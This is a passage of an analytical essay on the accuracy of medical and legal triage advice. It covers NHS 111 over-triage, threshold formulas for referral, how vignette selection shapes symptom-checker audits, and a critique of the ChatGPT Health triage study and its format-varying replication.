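The NHS 111 advice line provides better evidence of excessive caution. Most of its staff have no clinical training and follow decision software, but they can bring in a nurse or paramedic. Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, analysed 972,221 calls made about children between 2014 and 2017. Staff without clinical training recommended care at home in 0.9% of the calls they handled alone. The figure was 31% when a clinician was involved. Children whom clinicians advised to stay at home were less likely to go to an emergency department anyway, and those who did go were not clearly more likely to need a bed. Staff chose which calls to pass on, so some of the gap is probably because clinicians received easier cases. Still, a difference this large suggests that many families went to a doctor because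 the software was cautious.

The harm from these extra visits is usually attributed to crowding. Ahmed, Aqeel and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*, reviewed 13 observational studies and found that crowding consistently delays painkillers, antibiotics and stroke assessment, but the findings on deaths were mixed. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the professional body for emergency doctors in Britain, is more confident about the link to deaths. Its *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) estimates that long waits in England's emergency departments were associated with 15,860 excess deaths in 2025.

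RCEM attributes those deaths to a shortage of ward beds, which leaves very sick patients stuck in the emergency department, so it would be wrong to blame people with sprained ankles. RCEM also complains of pressure to concentrate on the least sick. Two studies have tried to measure how much minor cases delay other patients. *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* (2007) used records of 4.1 million visits to 110 departments in Ontario. Every ten extra minor cases in an eight-hour period lengthened other patients' stays by an average of 5.4 minutes, a delay described in the paper as negligible. Squires, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *What impact would reducing low-acuity attendance have*, simulated a large British hospital in which a fifth of patients had minor problems. Sending those patients to a family doctor on the same site between 9:00 and 17:00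 cut sicker patients' average stay by 29 minutes.

The two results may be closer than they look. At the Ontario rate, removing twenty minor cases from an eight-hour shift would save each of the other patients about 11 minutes. The British hospital may have been closer to its limit, where each extra patient causes more delay, and Squires and colleagues warn that their model is sensitive to its inputs. I give more weight to the Ontario figure because it comes from real departments, though it is over twenty years old. At that rate, one needless visit would delay each sicker patient by about half a minute, which is a real harm but a small one compared with a missed emergency.

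Much over-triage doesn't send people to the emergency department. When the tools in the Ceney audit recommended unnecessary care for a self-care case, they suggested a family doctor or similar service 81% of the time. The audit's best-known claim about service use is that 51% of results called for more resources than the guidelines recommended, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that only 25% of the advice was too urgent. The higher figure may include costlier services at the same level of urgency, such as an ambulance for someone who could have taken a taxi. Among self-care cases, both figures are about half.

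It is unclear whether symptom checkers change the total number of visits, because the eight studies Chambers and colleagues found had inconsistent results. Fewer visits aren't necessarily a success. In one randomised trial, people with respiratory infections who used a self-care website saw doctors less often than those who didn't, but they phoned the national advice line more and were ill for longer.

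Anxiety is harder to quantify. Ceney and colleagues named it as a harm of over-triage but didn't measure it. The best evidence is probably from the interviews by Kopka and colleagues, in which some people became more worried after reading a tool's advice.

People may also take cautious advice less seriously. In an English pilot that Chambers and colleagues describe, users generally planned to follow the online service's advice, but many of those told to call an ambulance or go to hospital planned to see a family doctor or look after themselves instead. Alamoudi and colleagues report an American study of a COVID-19 tool in which 53% of the patients classed as emergencies didn't visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them may have judged correctly that they didn't need to. But if people learn to discount the most urgent advice, they may discount it when it is right, and over-triage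 would then cause missed emergencies, which it is meant to prevent.

There is also evidence against going too far the other way. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* analysed 3.6 million calls about adults. About 320,000 people went to an emergency department after the service had recommended something less urgent, and hospitals admitted 39% of them, compared with 38% after more urgent advice. The similar rates don't show that the advice was useless, because people who go despite the advice may well be the ones who got worse, and the family doctor they saw may have sent some of them. But the admissions do show that a recommendation to stay away from hospital is wrong, or becomes wrong, for a good number of people.

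### Missed deadlines and needless referrals

The same rule applies to legal problems. p is the chance that the person must act soon, usually because a time limit is about to run out, and M is what they lose if they act too late. M can be large even when the dispute is simple, since a court may refuse to hear a valid claim that arrives a day late. O is the burden of an unnecessary appointment. If M is twenty times O, a 5% chance that the person must act soon is enough to justify sending them to a lawyer.

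Waiting is also riskier than it is in medicine. A doctor can tell someone with a sore ankle to come back if the toes go numb, and that instruction makes M smaller because the person will probably notice a serious problem in time. When a time limit expires, the person gets no such warning and may find out months later.

However, O can also be much larger. Unlike an emergency department, which has to see whoever comes, a free legal service has a fixed number of appointments and turns people away when they run out, as Legal Aid NSW's old drop-in clinics did. Suppose the next person in line has a 20% chance of an equally serious deadline. Giving the appointment to someone with a 5% chance then does more harm than good, and the threshold for a referral is 20% instead of 4.8%. A chatbot that sends everybody to legal aid "to be safe" moves the risk onto people it has never dealt with. This problem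 mostly disappears if the user can pay for an hour with a private lawyer, so the right advice depends partly on what help the user can get.

So far, escalating has meant asking for help. In law it can also mean taking a formal step as a precaution, and that step can do harm. Going to hospital with a sprain rarely makes it worse, but filing a claim costs money, and in England the loser usually has to pay much of the winner's legal costs. A lawyer's letter about a fence can turn a quarrel that would have ended on its own into a serious dispute, because the neighbour hires a lawyer too. Some steps mean giving up a right. In England, someone who writes to a creditor as a precaution may acknowledge the debt, which can restart the time limit for suing over it. A tenant who moves out early for fear of eviction may lose a home they would have kept if they had waited for the hearing.

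The rule can handle these cases if we count the loss from taking the step whether or not the case was urgent. If the step always causes a loss c and prevents a loss L when the case is urgent, it is worth taking when pL > c, so the threshold for p is c / L. This is the earlier formula with O = c and M = L − c.

In a hypothetical case, an employer owes a worker £10,000 in wages. She has made an internal complaint, and talks are going well. The time limit for a formal claim ends either this Friday or in several months, depending on how one reads the rules, and if she misses it she loses the £10,000. Filing now would end the talks and make her job less pleasant, a harm she values at £4,500, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the limit ends on Friday is above 45%. Asking a lawyer which date applies would cost £300. If the answer is Friday, she would file and lose £4,500 instead of £10,000,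 a saving of £5,500. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a Friday deadline is above 300 / 5,500, or about 5.5%.

At a 10% chance, then, "speak to a lawyer today" is good advice and "file today" is bad advice, although both are urgent. An audit that recorded only how soon the system told her to act would score them the same. The example assumes that the lawyer can determine the date, which isn't always true.

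### Agreeing on the facts but not on the urgency

In section one, one clinician wanted a swollen ankle examined tonight and the other was willing to wait two days. Suppose they both put the chance of an injury that can't wait at 7%. The first thinks a miss would be twenty times as bad as a needless visit, so her threshold for sending the patient in tonight is 4.8%, and she recommends going. The second thinks a miss would be nine times as bad, so his threshold is 10%, and he recommends waiting. Their advice differs because they weigh the harm of a miss differently, not because either has made a medical mistake.

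Some of the difference between twenty and nine may come from disagreement about facts the clinicians could look up, such as how often a missed fracture heals badly or how long the wait is at the local hospital. But no study can settle how many wasted evenings are as bad as a permanent limp. The clinicians may also disagree about whose interests count. One who thinks only of the patient will set O lower than one who also thinks of the other people in the waiting room. The patient might disagree with both, perhaps because she has no one to look after her children tonight, or because she is a dancer.

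Some experimental evidence suggests that doctors weigh benefits and harms in their own way even when they are given the figures. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, cases of possible lung clots and leukaemia. The cases included figures for the benefits and harms of treatment, and the instructions gave the probability above which treatment was justified. In the lung clot cases, the chance of a clot was always 50%, and fewer physicians chose to treat when the harms were larger relative to the benefits, as the rule predicts. But a model that also included how much each physician would regret failing to help, or harming someone needlessly, predicted their choices better than the published figures alone. The sample was small and the decisions were about treatment, so this is only suggestive for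 triage.

Legal advice probably leaves more room for such differences, because people want different things from a dispute. One worker would give up £10,000 to stay on good terms with her employer, and another would pay that much to take hers to court. Two lawyers could agree on the time limit and the strength of the claim and still disagree about whether to send a letter this week.

Experts who choose different triage levels may disagree about the probability of a serious injury, or about how much inconvenience is worth accepting to avoid missing one. If one clinician puts the probability at 2% and another at 15%, more facts about the ankle may bring them together. If both say 7% but choose different levels, more facts probably won't help, and the panel's majority vote is about how much inconvenience to accept. If a whole specialty leans towards caution, as psychiatric triage seems to, its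 clinicians may agree with each other and still set a lower threshold than their patients would. An auditor could separate estimates of risk from judgments about caution by asking each expert for a probability as well as a triage level.

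## How do the test cases shape the result?

Experts and AI systems can judge the urgency of a vignette only from the facts in it. The same system can therefore score differently on a different set of vignettes. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) gave five language models two sets of 45 vignettes on the same two days, with the same prompt. The models correctly triaged 58% of the vignettes in a set from 2015 and 68% of those in a new set taken from an internet forum.

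### Cases from textbooks

Many of the 2015 vignettes come from material for training health professionals. One describes a man with a painful, swollen eye. He could see the redness on his lower eyelid in a mirror, but the vignette also reports a normal examination of the eyeball, which he could only learn from a clinician. That result makes a serious eye problem less likely, so a system that receives it has an easier task than it would have with the man alone. Such details are common in the set. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* used only cases with examination or test results, which excluded just 12 of the 45.

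Some textbook cases describe problems that hardly anyone would look up. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) gives the example of recurrent mouth ulcers, which people easily recognise once they have had them. Still, in the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues, eight of the 14 studies of symptom checkers used fictitious vignettes written by medical professionals, and only three used real patients' cases that researchers entered afterwards.

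A larger set of vignettes doesn't help much if it comes from the same sources. For *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues (2024) compiled 400 vignettes from medical websites and exam material for doctors. Seven outside physicians reviewed each one and could reject it or propose changes. The team revised the rejected vignettes and resubmitted them until at least five of the seven accepted them. This probably catches mistakes and missing facts, but a case on which doctors split four to three can't enter the set until someone rewrites it. The researchers worked for Avey, whose symptom checker came first in the test. By contrast, the reproductive health vignettes in *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* deliberately include borderline cases, because they are common in practice and hard even for doctors.

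### Sampling what patients write

The RepVig method samples cases directly from the situation to which the results should apply. The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued that invented cases break up the natural connections between facts. For example, chest pain and breathlessness suggest different causes in an 85-year-old and a 20-year-old, so an author who varies age and symptoms independently writes cases that rarely occur.

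Kopka, Napierala and colleagues took their test cases for decisions about whether and where to seek care from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023. Removing duplicates and posts of more than 1,000 characters left 5,388. They then drew posts at random and excluded those that needed a picture, gave details such as blood values, contained too little information, or concerned symptoms a doctor had already seen. They set quotas for each type of symptom, such as five cases of musculoskeletal pain and one of chest pain, to match what people enter into symptom checkers. They read 526 posts to fill the 45 places. They corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise left the wording unchanged. Two physicians set the reference answers in the same way as in 2015.

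The test cases are more realistic than textbook cases, but they aren't a representative sample of what people write. The team excluded 423 of the 526 posts for reasons other than full quotas, and real users also include people who write only that their foot hurts. People who are seriously ill may not post on a forum, and the physicians classed only two of the 45 cases as emergencies.

The table compares the two sets. The last row shows what each group would have scored if the cases had been split equally among emergencies, non-emergency care and self-care, as in 2015.

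| Share triaged correctly | Apps, 2015 set | Apps, forum set | Language models, 2015 set | Language models, forum set | Laypeople, 2015 set | Laypeople, forum set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 54% | 75% | 67% | 50% | 68% | 79% |
| Non-emergency care | 61% | 76% | 88% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Self-care | 32% | 47% | 19% | 6% | 47% | 35% |
| All cases | 49% | 68% | 58% | 68% | 61% | 62% |
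| All cases, equal mix | 49% | 66% | 58% | 50% | 61% | 62% |

The language models' improvement disappears in the last row. They did worse on the forum's self-care cases and emergencies than on the textbook ones, but the published averages imply that 30 of the 45 forum cases called for non-emergency care, which the models nearly always recommended. With an equal mix of self-care, non-emergency and emergency cases, their score would have fallen from 58% on the textbook cases to 50% on the forum cases. The emergency figure comes from only two cases, but the score still falls without emergencies, from 53% to 51%.

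The apps improved at every level, so the mix can't explain their gain. However, their results on the 2015 set date from 2020, and the developers may have updated the apps before the forum test in the winter of 2023–24. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues also counted a forum case as solved if either of two testers received the right advice. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the cases. The same problem affects the rankings, which changed a lot. Drugs.com came first of 12 apps on the 2015 set and joint seventh on the forum set, while Symptomate rose from joint last to joint third.

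### How many cases, and in what proportions

The right mix of test cases depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the goal is to estimate how often a typical user gets the right advice, few of the cases should be emergencies, because typical users rarely have one. But two emergencies are too few to measure how reliably a system recognises them, since the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%. An auditor who wants both estimates can test plenty of cases at each urgency level, report the results for each level separately, and then weight those results by how common each level is among users.

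Good weights are hard to find, but Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes from Nationwide Triage Data*, derived some from 3.2 million assessments by German triage services. They sampled 50,000 assessments, grouped similar ones together, and had a language model write up one representative case per group. This produced 514 vignettes, each weighted to reflect the size of its group. The weighted set still contains too many women and too many cases in the category "as soon as possible", and it misses 20 of the 121 recorded symptoms. Each missing symptom occurred in less than 0.5% of the sample, but rare symptoms could be the important ones for a safety audit. Medical experts also need to review the vignettes before anyone uses them.

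There is no agreed minimum number of cases, and past evaluations have used anything from three to 400. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 60%. With 45 vignettes, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 45) = 0.14

The measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. For a single triage level with 15 vignettes, the margin is 25 percentage points either way, and with 400 vignettes it is about 5. These margins cover only random variation in which cases the auditor drew. Adding vignettes narrows them but doesn't reduce the bias from drawing cases from an unsuitable source.

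### When the system asks for a missing fact

A symptom checker may ask whether a cough is dry or brings up phlegm when the vignette mentions only a cough. The tester then has to guess an answer that a patient would know.

In Meczner's study, agreement on triage rose from a kappa of 0.51 with free entry to 0.71 under the restricted protocol. Most of that rise came from prescribing the main complaint, which alone brought kappa to 0.66. Under the restricted protocol, the testers, who were laypeople, were also told to decline any symptom that wasn't in the vignette, unless it was a synonym or a broader category of one that was. They could say yes to "pain in leg" if the vignette mentioned a painful knee, but not to "pain on walking".

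Individual testers were also inconsistent. When the three free testers re-entered the same vignettes about six months later, each received the same triage level for only 50% to 60% of the vignettes. Even under the restricted protocol, the share of correct diagnoses ranged from 44% for one tester to 57% for another. A developer could therefore raise the measured share of correct diagnoses by 13 percentage points through the choice of tester, a larger gain than many software updates would produce.

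Some of this variation came from carelessness and some from the vignettes. One vignette described a patient with multiple sexual partners but left out whether the patient used protection. All the testers answered no. The researchers, who worked for the company that makes the checker, scored this as a departure from the vignette, then added the missing detail and repeated the test. The three testers' entries fully matched the vignette in only 35 of 114 cases.

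Strict rules make results easier to repeat, but not necessarily more accurate. Meczner found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between the three groups of testers. The rules can also bias the advice, because a tester who answers "no" to every question the vignette leaves open may make the patient seem healthier than they are. Kopka and Feufel recommend answering "not sure", which can lead a cautious system to escalate. Hammoud and colleagues used physicians as testers because they can fill gaps sensibly, but a physician who recognises the disease may fill them with its typical symptoms and so help the system identify it.

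Testers could also give the task to a language model. In *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen*, a talk on comparing triage systems, Kopka (2026) describes simulated patients that receive a vignette, answer only the question asked, avoid clinical terms and invent plausible details where necessary. The talk lists the quality of such simulations as an open question. Invented details would make the conversation more natural but could change the correct triage level, so an auditor would have to check the reference answer against the full conversation.

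### Vignettes from past triage errors

Researchers can also take cases from records of past mistakes. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* began with 146 reports of wrong advice from Sweden, where healthcare providers must tell a government inspectorate about events that caused or could have caused serious harm. The researchers excluded 77 reports, mainly because they lacked structured information, but also because some described extremely atypical symptoms. Seven physicians entered the remaining cases into a symptom checker, and the team then excluded five more vignettes and a number of faulty entries. That left 64 vignettes and 390 trials, which produced the 91% accuracy and 94% safety reported in section one.

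These good results suggest that the checker would have given the right advice in many situations where people had made a dangerous mistake, provided the patient reported the same symptoms. But the test provides almost no evidence about over-triage, because nearly three-quarters of the cases needed immediate care and none were suitable for self-care. A system that always answered "immediately" would have been right in 294 of the 390 trials (75%).

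The test cases also can't show that the checker is better than the telephone service, because the sample includes only calls where the human advice was wrong. Suppose a second nurse took the same calls, and she is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the first nurse's. She would get about 90% of these calls right, although she may be no better than the first nurse. A fair comparison would need a sample of all calls, including those that the nurses handled well and the checker might not.

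The reference answers came from the Swedish national triage guidelines, which are also the basis of the checker's medical logic, so the audit partly tests how well the developers translated the guidelines into software. Where the developers departed from the guidelines, the audit counted errors. Two vignettes with identical medical information concerned children who were unusually thirsty or urinated a lot. The guidelines call for an assessment within a few hours, but the checker deliberately allows up to 24 hours if the child has none of several warning signs, such as vomiting or confusion. All 14 trials of these vignettes counted as under-triage, so this one decision, which may or may not be defensible, accounted for more than half of the 25 under-triage errors that lowered the checker's safety rate.

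The published margin of error for accuracy (88% to 94%) is also too narrow because it is calculated as if the 390 trials were independent, when they repeat 64 cases up to seven times each. If repeated trials of a case usually give the same result, the margin is closer to ±7 percentage points than ±3.

### The SCARF framework

In January 2026 Kopka and Feufel combined several of these improvements in the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). It has seven steps:

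1. Define the decision and the population that the audit is about, and sample vignettes that represent them. Assign the reference answers and decide how the system's possible outputs map to triage levels. For the reference answers, Kopka and Feufel recommend two panels of physicians, following El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*.
2. Try the vignettes on some symptom checkers and drop those with a zero or negative item-total correlation. Consider dropping vignettes that no checker solves, unless physicians can solve them and they are clinically plausible. Ideally, calculate how many vignettes the audit needs; in any case, use at least 45.
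3. Have at least two people enter every vignette into every system under a common protocol, and use the advice that most of them receive.
4. Convert the advice to three levels (emergency, non-emergency and self-care) and check whether a finer scale would change the results. Report how far the testers agreed, overall accuracy, accuracy at each level, safety, the tendency to over-triage, and the share of vignettes for which the system gave any advice.
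5. Interpret the results for the decision defined at the start. Developers can then improve the system and test it again, or move on.
6. Let users make triage decisions with the best systems and measure whether their decisions improve.
7. Run a clinical trial with real patients.

The order makes sense because the cheap tests come first and the last two steps measure what happens to people's decisions, but some details are weaker. If two testers receive different advice, there is no majority, and Kopka's June 2026 talk lists at least three testers. The minimum of 45 cases is a practical choice, since one person can write and enter that many in a reasonable time. Using three urgency levels makes studies easier to compare but hides errors. If someone should see a doctor today and the system recommends an appointment next week, both count as non-emergency care and the advice is scored as correct.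 The finer scale in step 4 would reveal this error, so it should not be optional in a safety audit.

### Dropping vignettes that good systems fail

The item-total correlation measures whether the systems that solve a vignette also do well on the other vignettes. For each system t, let x be 1 if it solves the vignette and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be its accuracy on the rest. The statistic is the ordinary correlation between x and y across systems:

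r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Suppose five systems solve 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of the other vignettes. If only the best three solve the vignette in question, the correlation between solving it and the score on the others is r = 30 / √(1.2 × 1,000) = 0.87. If only the worst two solve it, r is −0.87. If all of them or none of them solve it, r can't be calculated.

The rule comes from educational test theory. When weak students answer an exam question correctly and strong students get it wrong, the question may be confusing or the answer key may be mistaken. Either way, including the question makes the total score a worse measure of how well students know the subject. Similarly, including a vignette with a negative correlation makes a ranking of symptom checkers a worse measure of how well they perform.

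Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, tried the rule on the 45 forum cases. They compared each vignette only with others of the same urgency, because a system can be good at emergencies and poor at self-care. In results from 13 apps, six vignettes had negative correlations. They dropped these, then cut the set to 27 to keep the proportions of symptoms the same, choosing the vignettes with the highest correlations. The apps' accuracy on the 27 correlated almost perfectly with their accuracy on all 45 (0.995). A high correlation was likely, because the 27 are part of the 45 and were chosen using the same apps' results. The smaller set includes only one of the two emergencies.

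Thirteen apps are too few to judge individual vignettes. If a vignette's true correlation is 0.3, which would make it worth keeping, it still has roughly a one-in-six chance of showing a negative correlation with 13 apps. If all 45 vignettes were like that, about seven would fail by chance. The method did not work for language models. Nine vignettes were not solved by any model, seven more had negative correlations, and only six had positive ones, so Kopka and Feufel kept the full set. More models are available now, but if they tend to make the same mistakes, the statistic will still be hard to calculate.

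The rule would also remove some, but not all, of the cases on which experts disagree. For example, a vignette about hay fever might not mention whether the person has already tried antihistamines. Some physicians would recommend self-care and others a doctor's visit, and good systems might split in the same way. If the split is unrelated to how well the systems do on other cases, the true correlation is zero, and the measured correlation will be negative about half the time.

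But other divisive cases would pass easily. Suppose the five systems above differ mainly in how cautious they are, and their scores of 80% down to 40% are for self-care cases. The least cautious system scores highest because it is the most willing to tell people to stay at home. Now add an edge case for which half the experts would choose self-care and half a doctor's visit, and the panel settles on self-care. The three least cautious systems solve it, the other two don't, and the correlation is 0.87. The rule would keep this vignette and count it among the best in the set, even though it rewards systems for sharing the panel's attitude to risk.

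The correlation uses only the systems' answers and the reference answer, so it doesn't show how many experts chose something else. Kopka and Feufel didn't report whether the two physicians had first disagreed on the six dropped vignettes. That would be easy to check, because the physicians rated every case separately before discussing it. An auditor could use the correlation to flag vignettes for review, then drop those with mistakes, repair those with a missing fact, and keep the contested ones in a separate group. Dropping every flagged vignette may improve a ranking of symptom checkers, but it would also remove some of the cases in which users most need to know that doctors disagree.

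In the SCARF paper, Kopka and Feufel leave open the more basic question of whether accuracy, or a "correct" solution, should be the main outcome at all. Because assessing symptoms involves so much uncertainty, it may matter more whether the advice is safe and appropriate for the individual, and whether it increases or reduces the demand for care. An audit built around those outcomes would have to select its cases differently, since the item-total correlation can't be calculated without deciding which answers are correct.

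## How much of ChatGPT Health's measured failure came from the test?

The test probably caused a good deal of ChatGPT Health's measured failure, but nobody has measured how much, because the follow-up studies tested other systems. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, but that figure comes from only two conditions. When six other models answered the same emergency cases, their under-triage rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format. Those models also did much better than ChatGPT Health in the original format, so the format is unlikely to explain the whole failure rate.

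### The original test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot's section for health questions, on January 7, 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report sending it 960 prompts between January 9 and 11. They started with 30 clinical scenarios and wrote two versions of each. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood test results.

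The testers then varied each of the 60 vignettes using a factorial design, which covers every combination of several features. The four features were the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Each had two values, giving 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each vignette. Because everything else in the vignette stays the same, the design is good for testing whether one of these features changes the advice. It is less good for testing how a system handles a range of illnesses, because all 16 versions describe the same illness.

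ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It also had to give a short explanation and a confidence score. It was told to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

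Three physicians, who agreed closely, assigned one level to 30 of the vignettes (the clear cases) and two adjacent levels to the other 30 (the edge cases). In the clear cases, ChatGPT Health was right 35% of the time when the physicians' level was A, 93% for B, 77% for C and 48% for D.

Of the four features, only the dismissive comment from friends or family had a statistically significant effect, and only in edge cases. The researchers call this effect anchoring. The advice differed from that given to the baseline patient (a white man with no dismissive comment and no obstacle to care) in 32 of 240 responses with the comment and 8 of 240 without it. The published odds ratio is 11.7, with a confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6, while the raw counts give about 4.5. The published figure compares answers within the same vignette, which produces a higher ratio when some vignettes shift much more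 easily than others.

The effect looks real, but it is less alarming than the odds ratio makes it seem. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards waiting, the direction expected from a comment that plays down symptoms. Only three of the 480 edge-case responses were less urgent than the range the physicians considered acceptable, so nearly all the shifts towards waiting stayed within it. In clear cases that called for C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with the comment (13%) than without it (18%), but the difference could easily be chance.

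### Two conditions behind the 52%

One referee pointed out in the study's published *Peer Review File* that only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies. They were based on either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that mostly affects people with type 1 diabetes. Testing these four under 16 conditions gave 64 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of these, always by choosing C, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma.

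The asthma patient has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen is low and their carbon dioxide slightly high, which the researchers treat as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's explanations often mentioned the warning signs but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

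DKA accounted for the other five failures. In the examples the researchers published, ChatGPT Health recognised early or mild DKA but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five failures occurred in the version with blood results. Without the results, it recommended the emergency department 16 times out of 16.

After the referee's question, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The pooled figure isn't a better estimate of the real-world rate, since it also depends on which conditions the researchers chose. They ran the extra cases on January 27, and the model may have changed by then. But the contrast suggests that ChatGPT Health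 had trouble with emergencies that were still developing, not with emergencies in general.

The referee drew a similar conclusion and added that 960 prompts don't amount to 960 separate stress tests if the variations hardly affect the answers. The researchers agreed and added a sentence saying nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions, but they kept the 52% figure.

The emergency rate also excludes twelve scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding from the stomach, because both C and D were acceptable answers. In these scenarios, ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 99.5% of the time.

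Some of the over-triage in the mildest cases was probably sensible advice. The four scenarios with A as the reference answer were a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding. ChatGPT Health over-triaged these 34% of the time with measurements and 95% of the time without them. The reference answer stayed the same even when the reassuring results were left out. Someone who notices rectal bleeding and hasn't been examined has a good reason to see a doctor.

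### Would real users get worse advice?

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rate is probably a lower bound, because their vignettes are complete, well organised and unambiguous, whereas real people forget details or describe them badly. They see no reason to expect a system that misses half of the emergencies with clean information to do better with messy information. In the peer review file, they cite a review in which language models scored 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge but only 45–69% on tests of medical practice. The models in *CARE-Bench* rarely asked for missing facts, which also fits this argument.

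The argument is unconvincing because missing information was not the only important difference between the test and real use. The test also forbade questions and required a single-letter answer, and either restriction could have made the advice worse. A referee asked whether the researchers had tried other prompts and suggested letting the system answer freely. The researchers had tested only one template, with and without measurements. They added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

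The researchers' own data don't clearly support the argument either. Under-triage of emergencies was 56% with measurements and 47% without them, so the extra information didn't help, although the difference could be chance. The rate in real use also depends on how many emergencies look like textbook ones. In a reply to another referee, the researchers were more cautious than in the paper, saying that the size and direction of any difference would need direct testing.

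OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors. That is a fair point about realism, but we can't tell from it whether the product performs better or worse in typical use. OpenAI also says that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The researchers reply that people will use it for triage anyway, and that OpenAI's own health benchmark includes emergency referrals.

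### The same cases in other formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the test format affects triage results. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the researchers' region, so they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

Their first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. The five models were right 63.6% of the time under restrictions like those in the original test, and 70.1% of the time when they received ordinary patient messages and could reply freely. The largest effect came from an asthma case that each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three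 recommended it every time in free text, and two Claude models did so in both formats.

The forced letter didn't cause this failure by itself. In another part of the study, the researchers shortened the asthma message to a minimal one in a patient's words. The models still had to answer with a letter, and all five chose emergency care in each of their five runs. That version also used a different system prompt (the background instructions a model receives before the user's message), so it isn't clear which change helped.

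The second study is more informative about the original result because it used the 60 released vignettes, in their baseline version. Six models answered each vignette in four formats. The wording was either the original or a patient's message with the same facts, and the model was asked for either a letter or a free reply. The original wording with a letter was the original prompt. A physician checked the rewritten messages and had eight replaced, mostly because they had changed how urgent the case sounded. The table shows accuracy over all 60 vignettes.

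| Wording | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

This time the models did slightly worse in free text. In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural conversation rescues triage performance. They now say their results don't support this in general, and they changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability".

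The differences were much larger in the four emergency vignettes. The next table shows how often each one led to advice to go to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health's results come from the original study and cover all 16 conditions. Two language models judged the free-text replies, and where they disagreed the table gives both counts.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's message, letter | Six models, patient's message, free text |
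|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Under-triage | 52% | 17% | 21% | 50% |

Six models under-triaged in 17% of these responses with the original prompt, 35% with the original wording and a free reply, and 50% with a patient's message and a free reply.

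Ramaswamy and colleagues report 30 edge cases, while the replication reports a two-level range as the reference answer for only 24 of the 60 vignettes. The replication appears to have counted only the cases with the range C/D. The original supplement lists 24 of those, plus four with B/C and two with A/B, and a companion paper on the same vignettes gives the same breakdown. The miscount doesn't affect the emergency results.

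### When "today" counts as a miss

The models' replies are more reassuring than the 50% figure, which looks like a failure to recognise emergencies. Their advice for the asthma patient without measurements was to be seen that day, within hours, at an urgent care clinic or emergency department. Their replies for the DKA patient without measurements stated that the symptoms looked like DKA and advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check.

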